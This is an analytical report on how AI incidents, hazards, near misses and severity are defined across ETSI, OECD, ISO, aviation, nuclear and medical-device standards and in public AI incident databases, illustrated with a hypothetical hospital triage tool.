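ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out the form of the report. Its required "severity" field offers "serious hazard", "hazard", "incident", "serious incident", and then "incident" again. The repetition may be an error, since Part 1 also defines an "AI disaster", which the list omits. A bigger problem is that the field combines whether harm has occurred with how bad it is or could be. Someone who reads the list as a scale from mild to severe would rank a grazed knee, which is an "incident", above a near miss that could have killed hundreds of people, which is a "serious hazard".

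The form also requires a type of harm, even for a hazard, so anyone reporting a flaw has to predict what kind of harm it would cause. No field records whether the danger has passed. A reader would have to work that out from the description or from an optional field for the action taken in response.

India's standard, TEC 57090:2025, covers databases of AI incidents in telecommunications and critical digital infrastructure. The Gazette of India (2026) published it in April 2026 as an official standard under the Telecommunications Act. According to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*, the draft called for details of the application involved and the cause, location, sector and severity of harm, and prioritised learning from incidents over penalising those who report them. India has also proposed a similar standard on broadband cable networks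 to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (ITU, 2026).

An earlier proposal shows how a database can omit potential harm without anyone deciding to exclude it. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) sets out 30 fields for an incident record. Agarwal worked at the government centre that issued the Indian standard, though the standard may differ from the paper. Eight of the fields are for types of harm, from physical to human rights, but no field is for near misses or hazards. The AI Incident Database has a field for "harmed or nearly harmed parties". The proposal changes this to "affected parties", meaning those on whom the incident had an impact, which leaves out people who were nearly harmed.

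The paper's four proposed severity levels describe disruption that has already happened, from brief slowdowns to nationwide outages. If an engineer stops a faulty AI system minutes before it would have shut down a city's network, none of the levels applies. This gap could affect reporting duties as well as databases. In October 2026, India's telecom regulator proposed that telecom companies report AI incidents of critical and high severity, according to EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026). If the regulator graded severity as the paper does, companies would not have to report the averted shutdown.

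## Whether an incident requires harm

Most fields that used the word "incident" before AI policymakers adopted it apply it even to events that harm nobody. In the OECD's 2023 stocktaking of existing terms, Perset and colleagues found that technical standards usually use the word for an unexpected or unplanned event that could cause harm or disrupt normal operations, whether or not it does. Their examples are equipment malfunctions, power outages and data breaches. Seven months later, the OECD published a definition of an AI incident that requires harm.

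### Security, continuity and software standards

ISO/IEC 27035-1, *Information technology — Information security incident management* (2023), distinguishes security events from security incidents. An event is a sign of a "possible breach of information security or failure of controls". An incident is one or more such events that "can harm an organization's assets or compromise its operations". If a stranger logs into a hospital's records system with a stolen password and leaves without opening a file, the login is an incident even though the hospital has lost nothing, because such a login can harm it.

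The harm in this definition is harm to the organisation. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain why this suits conventional security, where an attacker exploits a weakness and harms whoever operates the system. AI safety also has to protect outsiders from the system. If a company's chatbot gives a customer dangerous medical advice, the customer may end up in hospital while the company's assets and operations are unaffected. A definition borrowed from security can therefore exclude the customer's injury, even if it includes events that harmed nobody.

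Security definitions also differ on whether an incident requires harm. The 2018 version of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which Perset and colleagues quote, limits incidents to events "determined to have an impact on the organization", so a failed attack would not normally qualify. ISA/IEC 62443, for industrial control systems, requires only that an event violate the system's security policy. The "control incident" in the US agencies' guidance on AI agents is similar, because it also requires a broken limit but not harm.

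ISO 22301, the standard for keeping an organisation running through a crisis, defines "incident" as broadly as 27035-1 does. ERA's *Incident* gives the definition as an event that "can be, or could lead to, a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis". According to ERA's *Disruption*, the standard calls an incident a disruption when it causes an "unplanned, negative deviation" from the expected delivery of products and services. A guide from the IEC also uses "incident" as the general word, calling an incident that resulted in harm an accident and one that did not a near miss.

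The broadest definition comes from systems engineering. *Systems and software engineering — System life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, 2023) counts as an incident any "anomalous or unexpected event, set of events, condition, or situation" during the life of a product or system. A condition is enough, so the triage tool's flaw is an incident from the day the technicians find it. Harm matters only in the definition of a "problem", which is an incident whose cause someone has to analyse and correct so that it does not happen again and cause loss of life or damage to property or natural resources.

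ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering — Incident management* (May 2026) keeps the same definition. It explicitly covers defects that arise during development and lists "bug reports" as another name for incident reports. A software company with 300 open bug reports could truthfully report 300 open incidents, but a newspaper that repeated the figure would mislead its readers.

A definition that does not require harm can still leave out harmful events. When the employer secretly monitors staff with face recognition, the system does exactly what the employer wants. Nothing anomalous or unexpected has happened, so the monitoring would probably not be an incident under 15288. It would probably not be one under ISO 55001 either, a standard for managing assets that defines an incident as an "unplanned event or occurrence", according to a second ERA entry for the word. A supplier could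 make a similar argument about the triage tool. If the supplier states in the manual that the tool underrates 2% of patients with chest pain, each wrong score is arguably expected.

### Aviation, nuclear power and medical devices

Aviation has separate words for harmful and less harmful events. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *30 years of investigating serious incidents* gives the definitions from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation. An accident is an occurrence in which someone is killed or seriously injured, the aircraft suffers damage that affects its operation or needs major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An incident is any other occurrence that "affects or could affect the safety of operation", so the term excludes fatal crashes.

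Aviation incidents can involve harm, though. An event that bruises a passenger's arm can still be an incident, because a bruise is not a serious injury. *Important definitions taken from ICAO Annex 13*, from Malta's air accident bureau (BAAI), lists damage that does not make an event an accident, including damage limited to an engine, the tyres or the wing tips. An airline could therefore face a large repair bill after an event classed only as an incident.

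Aviation defines a "serious incident" as one with a "high probability of an accident". The version that BAAI reproduces uses "an accident nearly occurred" instead. Both versions include a note that the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

When an event did not end in an accident, the AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident investigation authority, judges how probable an accident was. Investigators ask whether the event could credibly have become an accident, how many defences remained to prevent one, and how robust those defences were. They ignore the defences that failed. If several remaining defences would have had to fail at the same time for an accident to happen, the event is an ordinary incident. If few or no defences remained, or only luck prevented an accident, it is a serious incident.

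The same method works for the triage tool at stage 2. The credible accident is a heart attack at home, and the tool has already failed as a defence. This was a serious incident if the nurse's check was the only one left before the man went home, but an ordinary one if a doctor and a senior nurse also had to review every patient before discharge.

This is a practical answer to the OECD experts' difficulty in judging how close an event had come to harm, but it works only if investigators can list the defences. They can do that for a cockpit or an emergency department. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone at home, the only defence may be that person's good sense, and the company has no record of it.

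The lower levels of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) are "incidents" and the upper levels are "accidents". Perset and colleagues quote definitions that separate the two by severity, though they describe the split as one between potential and actual harm. An accident has "significant consequences to people, the environment or the facility", and an incident is less severe. An event with minor consequences can therefore be an incident even though it did some harm. Damage to the facility also counts, so a melted reactor core is an accident even if no radiation reaches anyone.

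EU law on medical devices does not require harm for an event to count as an incident. An incident is any malfunction or deterioration in the performance of a device on the market. The term also covers inadequate information from the manufacturer, undesirable side effects, and user errors caused by the device's ergonomics. A serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious threat to public health. This includes harm that has occurred, was averted or may still occur. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act took a similar approach, but legislators later dropped it.

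"Serious incident" has incompatible meanings in aviation and medicine. In aviation, it includes two airliners missing each other by a few metres, but not a fatal collision. In medicine, it includes both an infusion pump fault that kills a patient and a similar fault that a nurse notices in time.

### The OECD's choice

The OECD set up its expert group on AI incidents in January 2023. According to *Name it to tame it*, the definitions it published in May 2024 resulted from more than 18 months of deliberation among experts and policymakers. The definitions of an incident and a hazard are nearly identical, apart from the link to harm:

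| Part of the definition | AI incident | AI hazard |
|---|---|---|
| What occurs | An "event, circumstance or series of events" | The same |
| The part played by AI | The "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" | The same |
| The link to harm | "directly or indirectly leads to" | "could plausibly lead to" |
| The harm | Harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment | An AI incident, meaning any of the same harms |

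Perset and Aranda clarify both definitions. "Use" includes intentional or unintentional misuse, and uses the developer never intended. The events can include malfunctions and interactions between several AI systems, such as agents. A hazard can arise at any stage of a system's life and lie in its design, its training or the setting in which people use it. Hazards also include near misses.

The definitions draw on the stocktaking of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, from which Perset and Aranda conclude that actual harm is "often associated with the concept of an incident". That is a weak basis for requiring harm. The stocktaking's table lists nine definitions of "incident", from fields ranging from security to aviation, and only the one from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework clearly requires the event to have already had an effect.

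The requirement of harm seems to come from earlier definitions. The OECD's 2022 working definition already covered only events that "caused harm". Perset and Aranda also name the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident as a source, and by March 2024 that definition required harm too. The OECD's definition of an ordinary incident closely follows the Act's wording, but omits the conditions that harm to health or property must be serious and that a disruption must be serious and irreversible.

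The OECD could have called harmful events "accidents", the term used in aviation. Perset and colleagues point out that "accident" suggests nobody intended the harm, which would be misleading because some people use AI to hurt others, for example with deepfakes. Cybersecurity experts prefer "incident" for the same reason. This is a good argument against "accident", but it doesn't explain why an incident has to involve harm, since those experts also use "incident" for harmless events.

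The definition of a hazard changed more during drafting. An earlier version covered any situation in which the risk from an AI system, "or the perception thereof", was relevant to a possible harm. Under that wording, a safe product might have counted as a hazard because of a public scare. The final version dropped the reference to perception and required the harm to be plausible.

Because the OECD counts an event as an incident only if it involves harm, a journalist or minister who reads that there were 50 AI incidents last month can assume that all 50 involved harm. But people who already use the word differently will misunderstand each other. When the nurse catches the low score, the hospital's safety officer may file an incident report, while an OECD analyst will classify the same event as a hazard. The OECD also has no single word for the two categories, so its publications have to refer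 to "incidents and hazards".

The definitions do not settle which events people must report. Perset and Aranda leave each country to decide which incidents and hazards to address. Wei and Heim treat how far a risk has materialised as one of seven separate choices in designing a reporting system. A government could adopt the OECD's narrow definition of an incident and still require companies to report hazards.

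### What could "plausibly" lead to harm

The OECD does not define "plausibly". There is no minimum probability, as aviation's "high probability" implies, and no time limit.

The triage tool's flaw in the earlier example should count as a hazard on any sensible reading. Each patient's chance of harm was only 1 in 10,000, but the hospitals could expect 20 harms a year. Plausibility therefore cannot mean that harm is likely in a particular case. A better test is whether the flaw could credibly lead to an injury, as it could here.

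If a developer finds the same flaw in a prototype and scraps the prototype, there is no such path, and the flaw is no longer a hazard. It might become one again if the developer reused the training data in another product.

A general-purpose chatbot that works as designed is much harder to classify. With millions of users, it will eventually give someone bad medical advice, and that person may act on it. Because this path to harm is credible, ordinary use of the chatbot could be a hazard. Perset and Aranda write that hazards are "not simply AI models in general but also" elements of a system's design, training and operating context. This wording seems to imply that models in general can be hazards too, in which case the term covers most AI products on sale.

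The phrase "might lead" in the medical-device law is just as loose as "could plausibly lead", but it applies only when there is already an incident, such as a malfunction or an inadequate manual. Similarly, 15288 requires something anomalous or unexpected. The OECD's definition requires only the "development" or "use" of a system, so it can cover the secret monitoring of staff, where nothing malfunctions. When the harm is only potential, the definition is no longer limited by the need to find a harm, but only by the word "plausibly".

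The definition covers risks as well as events. Perset and Aranda include AI-related risks "to the extent that such risks could lead to AI incidents", whereas Guide 51 distinguishes hazards from risks. Under the OECD's approach, the estimate of 20 harms a year might itself describe a hazard as soon as the hospitals start using the tool. This is not a problem for a database that tracks emerging threats, but a reporting law that used the definition would still need an event to start the deadline.

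### "Directly or indirectly"

Participants in the OECD's expert workshops on voluntary reporting warned that the causal chain behind an AI incident may be hard to prove. They wanted guidelines that distinguished causing an incident from nearly causing it or contributing to it. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework, also by Perset and colleagues, partly does this with six categories of link between an AI system and an incident.

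Three of the categories are direct:

- The system is the main cause, as when a self-driving car misreads road signals and crashes.
- It contributes, as when an AI traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency response.
- It fails to act, as when a fraud detector misses suspicious transactions.

The other three are indirect:

- People rely on the system too much or deliberately misuse it. In one example, a physician accepts a wrong treatment that an AI tool has suggested.
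- A developer, operator or user makes a mistake. For instance, a driver stops an autonomous car from changing lanes to avoid a collision.
- The system works as intended but breaks the law, for example on data protection.

The heart attack at stage 3 fits several of these. The tool's output was wrong, which makes it a direct cause. The staff trusted the score, which is overreliance. If the flaw came from poor training data, a developer also made a mistake. The framework allows a reporter to select all three. The choice does not affect whether the event is an incident, because the definition covers both direct and indirect links.

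Neither the definition nor the categories limit how remote the link between the AI system and the harm can be. Suppose an AI route planner sends a delivery driver down a quiet street, and the driver speeds and hits a cyclist. The driver would not have met that cyclist on any other route, so in a loose sense the use of the planner led to the injury. Few people would call this an AI incident, but the category for contributing factors covers a "supportive or secondary role", and someone who read that phrase literally could report the injury under it.

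The plausibility test applies only to hazards. A chain of events too unlikely to have been called a hazard is still an incident if it happens and hurts someone. This seems right, because an injury that nobody foresaw is worth investigating.

### How the 2025 framework records a hazard

To build the reporting framework, Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its AI Incidents Monitor and the independent AI Incident Database. They kept 29. Ten of these appeared in at least three sources, and the other 19 added information that the ten did not cover. They cut the criteria about the details of the harm from 17 to four.

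Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity
- the type of harm.

There is no separate form for hazards. The reporter records a hazard in the severity field, where the options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". Someone reporting a hazard must still fill in a "description of the incident", so the form uses "incident" as the general word, much as the older standards do.

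If the hospital reported the triage tool's error at stage 2 or stage 3, it would submit the same information about itself, attach a record of the same wrong score and choose "physical" as the type of harm. Apart from the free text and the attachments, the main difference among the mandatory fields would be the severity, which is "serious hazard" at stage 2 and "serious incident" at stage 3. If the hospital chose the wrong severity, anyone who sorted the reports by that field would mistake a potential heart attack for an actual one, or the reverse.

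The severity field also accepts more than one answer. A reporter could usefully select both "serious incident" and "serious hazard" at stage 3, when the patient has suffered harm and the flaw still threatens others. But another reporter might select both because they are unsure whether anyone was hurt, and the framework does not define what two answers mean. A separate yes-or-no question about whether harm has occurred would avoid this confusion, and the OECD's own list of dimensions already separates the occurrence of harm from severity.

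The question about how the AI system is related to the incident is also awkward for hazards, because at stage 1 the technicians would have to say how the tool was related to an incident that has not happened. As in ETSI's form, no field records whether the danger has passed, which it has at stage 2.

The date of first known occurrence is optional. That suits a flaw, which may have no clear starting date, but an authority that wanted to check whether a company had reported on time would have to require more information. The framework lets countries that use it make more fields mandatory.

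### The triage tool under each definition

The table classifies the three stages of the triage example under the main definitions. Several of these definitions were not meant for hospital software, so their entries are analogies. The table assumes that the flaw is unexpected and that the tool counts as a medical device.

| Definition | Stage 1: technicians find the flaw in testing | Stage 2: the nurse catches the low score | Stage 3: the patient has a heart attack |
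|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27035-1 (information security) | Not an incident, only a weakness | Incident | Incident |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, 2018 | Not an incident | Arguable | Incident |
| ISO 22301 (business continuity) | Probably not an incident | Incident | Incident |
| ISO 55001 (asset management) | Probably not an incident | Incident | Incident |
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 (systems engineering) | Incident | Incident | Incident |
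| Annex 13 (aviation) | Not an incident | Incident, or serious incident if few defences were left | Accident |
| INES (nuclear) | Probably not an incident | Incident | Accident if the man dies, otherwise possibly an incident |
| EU medical-device law | Serious incident if the tool is already on the market | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| OECD (AI) | Hazard | Hazard | Incident |

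## Near misses and alleged harm in AI incident databases

Public AI incident databases differ mostly in how they treat near misses. When the nurse at stage 2 catches the low score, one database would label the event a hazard, another might accept it as an incident, and a third might leave it out.

### What makes an event a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Unlike a hazard, which persists, it happens at a particular time. The triage tool's flaw is a single hazard that produced 180 near misses a year in the earlier estimate.

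A near miss differs from a harmless malfunction in that it could have caused harm. Suppose the tool gives too low a score to a man whom a heart specialist is already treating. The score is just as wrong as the one at stage 2, but nobody's care depends on it. This line is harder to draw, because almost any malfunction could have hurt someone if enough of the facts had been different, for example if the specialist had been late that day. A usable definition has to limit how far people may change the facts when they judge whether harm could have occurred.

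Perset and colleagues quote the IEC's definition of a near miss as an incident without harm. This definition does not require that the incident could have caused harm, so its scope depends on what counts as an incident. If any anomalous event is an incident, as in the systems engineering standard 15288, the score that the specialist ignored is also a near miss.

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, a cybersecurity law for sectors such as energy and health care, defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or network services, but that was "successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". This covers both an attack that a firewall blocks and one that fails by luck. But a compromise may come well before any harm to a person. If a thief copies patient files and never uses them, NIS2 treats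 the theft as an incident rather than a near miss, because the files are no longer confidential.

### Why the OECD merged near misses with hazards

The OECD's experts had a preliminary scale that ran from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident, but they later merged near misses with hazards. Perset and colleagues illustrate the scale with self-driving cars. Cars on sale with a known defect are a hazard. If one fails to stop at a junction, that is a near miss if no harm follows and an incident if it causes harm. Participants in the OECD's workshops agreed that a definition should be able to capture events in which an AI system "nearly caused" harm, so that people could learn from them.

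Stage 2 shows why the experts found it hard to judge objectively how close an event had come to harm. If closeness means time, the man was not very close, because the nurse caught the wrong score within minutes and the heart attack might have been days away. If it means the number of checks left, he was very close, assuming nobody else would have looked at the score. If it means probability, the earlier estimate was that one wrong score in ten ended in harm, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is close.

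But the hospital can classify stage 2 without measuring closeness. It has to know whether the tool gave a real patient a wrong score, whether that score could have affected his care, and whether he came to harm. Its records should show the first and third. The second takes some judgement, but no more than the word "plausibly" already requires in the OECD's definition of a hazard. The experts therefore had a good reason not to rank near misses by how close they came to harm, but it is a weaker reason for putting them in the same class as flaws that have not yet affected anyone.

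The draft definition of a near miss had a different problem. It covered only events in which harm was avoided "as a matter of circumstance and not due to safety measures". An empty junction is a circumstance and an emergency brake is a safety measure, but the nurse's check could be either. If the hospital had told the nurse to check every score, the check was a safety measure and stage 2 was not a near miss. If the nurse merely happened to glance at the screen, stage 2 was a near miss. Under the National Academies' definition, which includes harm avoided by prevention, stage 2 is a near miss in either case.

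Since the merger, a count of hazards does not separate flaws from near misses. Wei and Heim avoid this problem by grouping near misses with harmful events instead.

### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts an event as near harm only if the system helped to create a chain of events that could readily have led to harm, and something independent of the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm.

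The nurse's case may differ from that of the worker who cuts the power, because the guide's notion of an AI system can include human operators and the workflow around the software. If the hospital introduced the tool on condition that a nurse reviews every score, the review is arguably a built-in safeguard, and the event no longer counts as near harm. A careful hospital would then have fewer incidents than a careless one even if the tool made the same mistakes in both. This makes sense for a record of narrow escapes, but measuring how often the tool fails would also require the cases that the safeguard caught.

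Hazards that have not led to any event belong to a separate class called "issues". An earlier page from the AI Incident Database defines an issue as "a risk of a harm event". The current guide defines it as an alleged harm or near harm that has "yet to occur or be detected". The words "or be detected" extend the class to harm that may already have happened unnoticed, such as the effects of a biased hiring tool that nobody has audited. Participants in the OECD's workshops also wanted a tier for systems reasonably suspected of having caused unidentified incidents.

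The editors normally leave out errors that occur only in testing and attack demonstrations that harm nobody. A chatbot's wrong answer usually counts as an issue or a product error unless someone relies on it and is harmed as a result.

The AIAAIC Repository's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers a sudden event that "causes or potentially causes harm", but only if the event takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. This seems to exclude the near miss at stage 2, where a doctor sees a patient sooner than the tool advised. ISO 22301, the business continuity standard, has the same list but requires only that an incident could lead to one of the things on it. The AIAAIC also requires that the event "becomes public", so an injury that a hospital keeps secret is not an incident under its definition.

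The OECD's monitor, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, uses language models to label each event as an incident or a hazard. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the models go through about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keep between 10 and 30. They also label each article about an event, and the event takes the most common label among its articles.

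The OECD's monitor uses a majority of articles to determine whether someone was hurt, which is a questionable method. Suppose the first reports of a robotaxi crash say a passenger walked away uninjured, but the passenger dies of internal bleeding a week later. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. The monitor could then list the same crash twice, once as a hazard and once as a fatal incident.

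The table applies the three definitions to versions of the triage case, assuming that each one reaches the press.

| Version | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher publishes the flaw before any hospital uses the tool | Issue | Probably not an incident | Hazard |
| A nurse with the job of checking scores catches the error | Arguably not an incident | Doubtful | Hazard |
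| A passing nurse happens to notice the error | Incident (near harm) | Doubtful | Hazard |
| Staff send the man home and he turns out to be fine | Doubtful, as nothing intervened | Doubtful | Hazard |
| The man dies and his family blames the tool | Incident | Incident | Incident, if most articles report it as harm |

The fourth version is the most worrying near miss because every check failed and the man escaped harm only by luck. It is also hard to classify under the AI Incident Database's guide, which describes a near miss as a case where some external factor prevented the harm.

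### Harm that somebody alleges

Calling a harm "alleged" means that people do not know what happened. "Near" and "potential" express a different kind of doubt. In a near miss, for example, people know that no harm occurred and are judging what could have happened.

In the last version in the table, the family might sue, claiming that the staff discharged the man because of the tool's score. The hospital might answer that the doctor never looked at the score. Everyone agrees that the man died, but the tool's part in his death is only alleged. In other cases the harm itself is disputed, such as when a company denies that a leak exposed anyone's data.

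If the family turns out to be wrong, AI played no part in the death, so the event is not a near miss and does not belong in an AI incident database. An event can also be both a near miss and an unproven allegation. For example, someone may claim that a voice-cloning scam nearly emptied their account before a bank employee stepped in, but have no proof that the caller used AI.

Atherton and McGregor write that the AI Incident Database records publicly documented allegations and does not independently adjudicate every claim. Its editors want at least one source that clearly supports the essentials of an event, and they express any remaining doubt in the wording. They use "allegedly" in the title while a lawsuit is pending, and still describe wrongdoing as alleged if the case settles without an admission. Once a court or regulator has formally found a violation, they state it as fact.

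Including alleged harm before a court has ruled is a reasonable policy for a public archive, since a ruling may take years and most cases never reach court. The policy means that a researcher who counts the entries is counting allegations.

The OECD's experts also considered including alleged harm in their definition. One draft had "allegedly" in square brackets before "caused harm", but the OECD left the word out of the definition it published in 2024. The OECD's incident monitor still takes its facts from news reports, which the OECD does not independently verify. Many of the monitor's incidents are therefore also alleged harms, although the OECD does not label them as alleged.

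### What researchers found in the records

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, and 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor. They warn against reading trends into such totals, which rise when people report more incidents or use AI more, even if the systems are no more harmful. Their framework estimates harm and exposure separately and classifies the trend in each. Their main case study shows that the records thoroughly mix actual and potential harm, which the framework does not separate.

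The study looked at conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 12 matching entries for 2025:

- six cases of individual suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts
- three reports of safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers
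- three composite accounts, such as one based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

Only the first group clearly describes harm to particular people. The model estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm across all 12 entries, nearly all of them from two of the composite accounts. The OECD's monitor produced 77 matches for the same year. After the researchers removed composite accounts and duplicates, three cases remained, with a harm count of four.

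The researchers also made their own estimate, mainly by extending OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to other chatbots. They put the number of conversations with a harmful or inadequate response at 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations about self-harm increased faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such a response fell from about 60% to a third. They classified the trend as "mitigating" (more exposure but less harm per conversation), with a weight of 58.6%.

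The gap between four and 4 million is due partly to under-reporting and partly to definitions. The estimate counts the chatbot's response itself as the harm. Most people would call it a near miss if a user ignored a dangerous answer, but an answer that deepens someone's despair has done psychological harm. The figures don't show how many of the 4 million belong to each group.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded harms as a lower bound, reasoning that the true number cannot be smaller. This is probably a safe assumption in practice because so much harm goes unreported, but a total that includes allegations, safety tests and near harm could exceed the true number.

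Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tried harder to isolate actual harm in *Whose Risks Count?*. In September 2026 they pooled the records of all three databases. For events that appeared only in the OECD's monitor, they used a language model to select those in which harm had occurred and an AI system had played a part. They did not screen the AI Incident Database or the AIAAIC Repository this way, although both accept some events that harmed nobody. After grouping reports of the same event, they had 9,001 incidents, 6,129 from the OECD's monitor and 2,872 from the other two.

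The study's headline figure of 1,901 incidents is smaller because it includes only incidents for which a company involved had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) both before and after the incident. Allmendinger and colleagues applied this filter, which is unrelated to harm, because they were studying whether companies warn investors about AI risks. The coding rules exclude harm that a source merely fears but accept harm alleged in a lawsuit, a complaint or an investigation, so citing 1,901 as the number of AI incidents with confirmed harm would be a mistake.

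One of the 1,901 is a Stanford experiment in which researchers ran recorded interviews through speech recognition systems from five companies and found average word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Allmendinger and colleagues record this as harm to the rights of a group. Under a definition that requires a loss, the experiment revealed only a hazard, because nobody in it lost anything.

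For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before or after the incident. The companies' filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies reported just 33 of the incidents themselves. SEC filings are unlikely to include near misses, because companies only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important.

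### What the press misses

Press-based databases depend on which incidents journalists hear about and who submits their articles. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most submissions came from people who happened to read an article about an incident.

Before a harm can appear in an AI incident database, someone has to notice it, recognise AI's part in it, record it and pass it on to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up and accept the report. Mengesha and colleagues argue that sudden, dramatic events with vocal English-speaking victims are the most likely to be included. They contrast these with a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real but spread thinly, and the lender may replace the model before anyone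 has described the pattern.

Near misses are generally less likely than actual harms to be reported. They leave no victim to complain and no injury for a doctor to record, and the people who know about them often work for the organisation that made the mistake. Mengesha and colleagues note that failed attacks, which are near misses in a sense, go unreported. In the group of hospitals that expects 20 harms and 180 near misses a year, a newspaper might cover one or two of the harms and probably none of the near misses. The 20 visa applications became public because Anthropic disclosed them.

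Harm also has more chances than a near miss to come to light later. A lawsuit or an investigation can bring an old injury into the news, but people seldom sue over near misses. Allmendinger and colleagues found a median gap of 117 days between the date a harm began and the date under which a database listed it, among cases where they could find both dates.

The hazards in the OECD's monitor do not make up for this. They account for 37% of its entries, but that share does not show that the press covers potential harm well. A hazard there can be a standing flaw or a near miss, and Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitor also includes trend stories and accounts of possible vulnerabilities. Near misses have no label of their own, so readers cannot pick them out.

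Mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. A low number of near misses involving a product in a public database is therefore very weak evidence that the product is safe.

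## How severity is graded

Whoever records an event also has to grade how bad it was. Suppose one robotaxi runs a red light and misses four schoolchildren on the crossing by a metre, and another bumps a cyclist at walking pace, grazing the cyclist's elbow. Only the second event hurt anyone, but most people would investigate the red-light event first because it could have killed the children.

A severity scale can measure how bad the harm was or how bad it could have been. Many scales mix the two, which matters if the grade also decides who has to report. According to Perset and colleagues, participants in the OECD's workshops expected severity to help decide this.

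### Two questions on one ladder

The preliminary scale from the OECD's experts ranks the red light, a near miss, below the grazed elbow, an incident. Merging near misses with hazards did not fix this. The experts also added the term "serious hazard", but if someone reads the new terms as a ranking, as they might on ETSI's form, the graze still ranks above the red light.

This ordering causes practical problems. A regulator that had staff for ten investigations and started with the highest grade would investigate every grazed elbow before any case of running a red light. A rule that required reports of "incidents and above" would cover every graze but miss the near-catastrophes.

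The severity scale also distorts trends. Suppose robotaxis with the same fault run 50 red lights without hitting anyone, then one runs a 51st and kills a child. The grade rises from hazard to serious incident, although the fault was just as dangerous the first time.

Putting actual harm first makes some sense for compensation, since a near miss leaves nobody to compensate, but less sense for preventing future deaths.

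### A grid with two axes

The repair is to grade severity on one axis and record on the other whether the harm has occurred, which the OECD calls materialisation. Perset and Aranda already list the two as separate dimensions of harm. But their suggested values for severity begin with "hazard, incident, serious incident", which brings materialisation back in. The grid works only if the words for severity do not also indicate whether anyone came to harm. The OECD's terms then fit into it like this:

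| | Minor | Serious | Disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Potential harm** | Hazard: a robotaxi nearly scrapes a parked bicycle | Serious hazard: the red light | Serious hazard: a flaw that could cut off a city's ambulances for days |
| **Actual harm** | Incident: the grazed elbow | Serious incident: a robotaxi kills a pedestrian | Disaster: the flaw does cut off the ambulances |

A regulator can now read down the "serious" column to decide what to investigate, or along the bottom row to count the harm done.

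Some events belong in two cells. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. One of their ten cases was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which programs use to log in. On a five-level scale, Gomez and colleagues graded the actual harm at 2 to 3 and the harm an attacker could have done at 4 to 5. A form that allowed only one cell would leave out one of these grades, so it is safer to give every event two, one for actual harm and one for potential harm.

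The second grade, for potential harm, depends on judgement. A grader can imagine almost any fault causing a death, while a company grading its own near miss has a reason to assume a milder outcome. A rule could limit the grade to credible outcomes, as Hong Kong's air accident investigators do. People may still disagree about the potential harm, but that would not change the record of actual harm.

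### The OECD's serious incidents, serious hazards and disasters

The OECD's definition of a serious incident covers the same four kinds of harm as its definition of an ordinary incident, but the harm has to be serious, and a disruption of critical infrastructure also has to be irreversible. A death always counts as serious. Perset and Aranda leave other judgements to each country because they consider seriousness highly dependent on context. Two countries that adopt the same definition can therefore grade the same event differently.

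The OECD defines a disaster as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and "may test or exceed its capacity to cope", based on definitions from the UN's disaster-reduction office and the Red Cross. This definition measures harm relative to the victims' resources rather than by its absolute size. If a faulty AI system cut off the water of 5,000 people on a remote island, that could be a disaster. The same failure in one district of a large city probably would not be, because the city could send water tankers.

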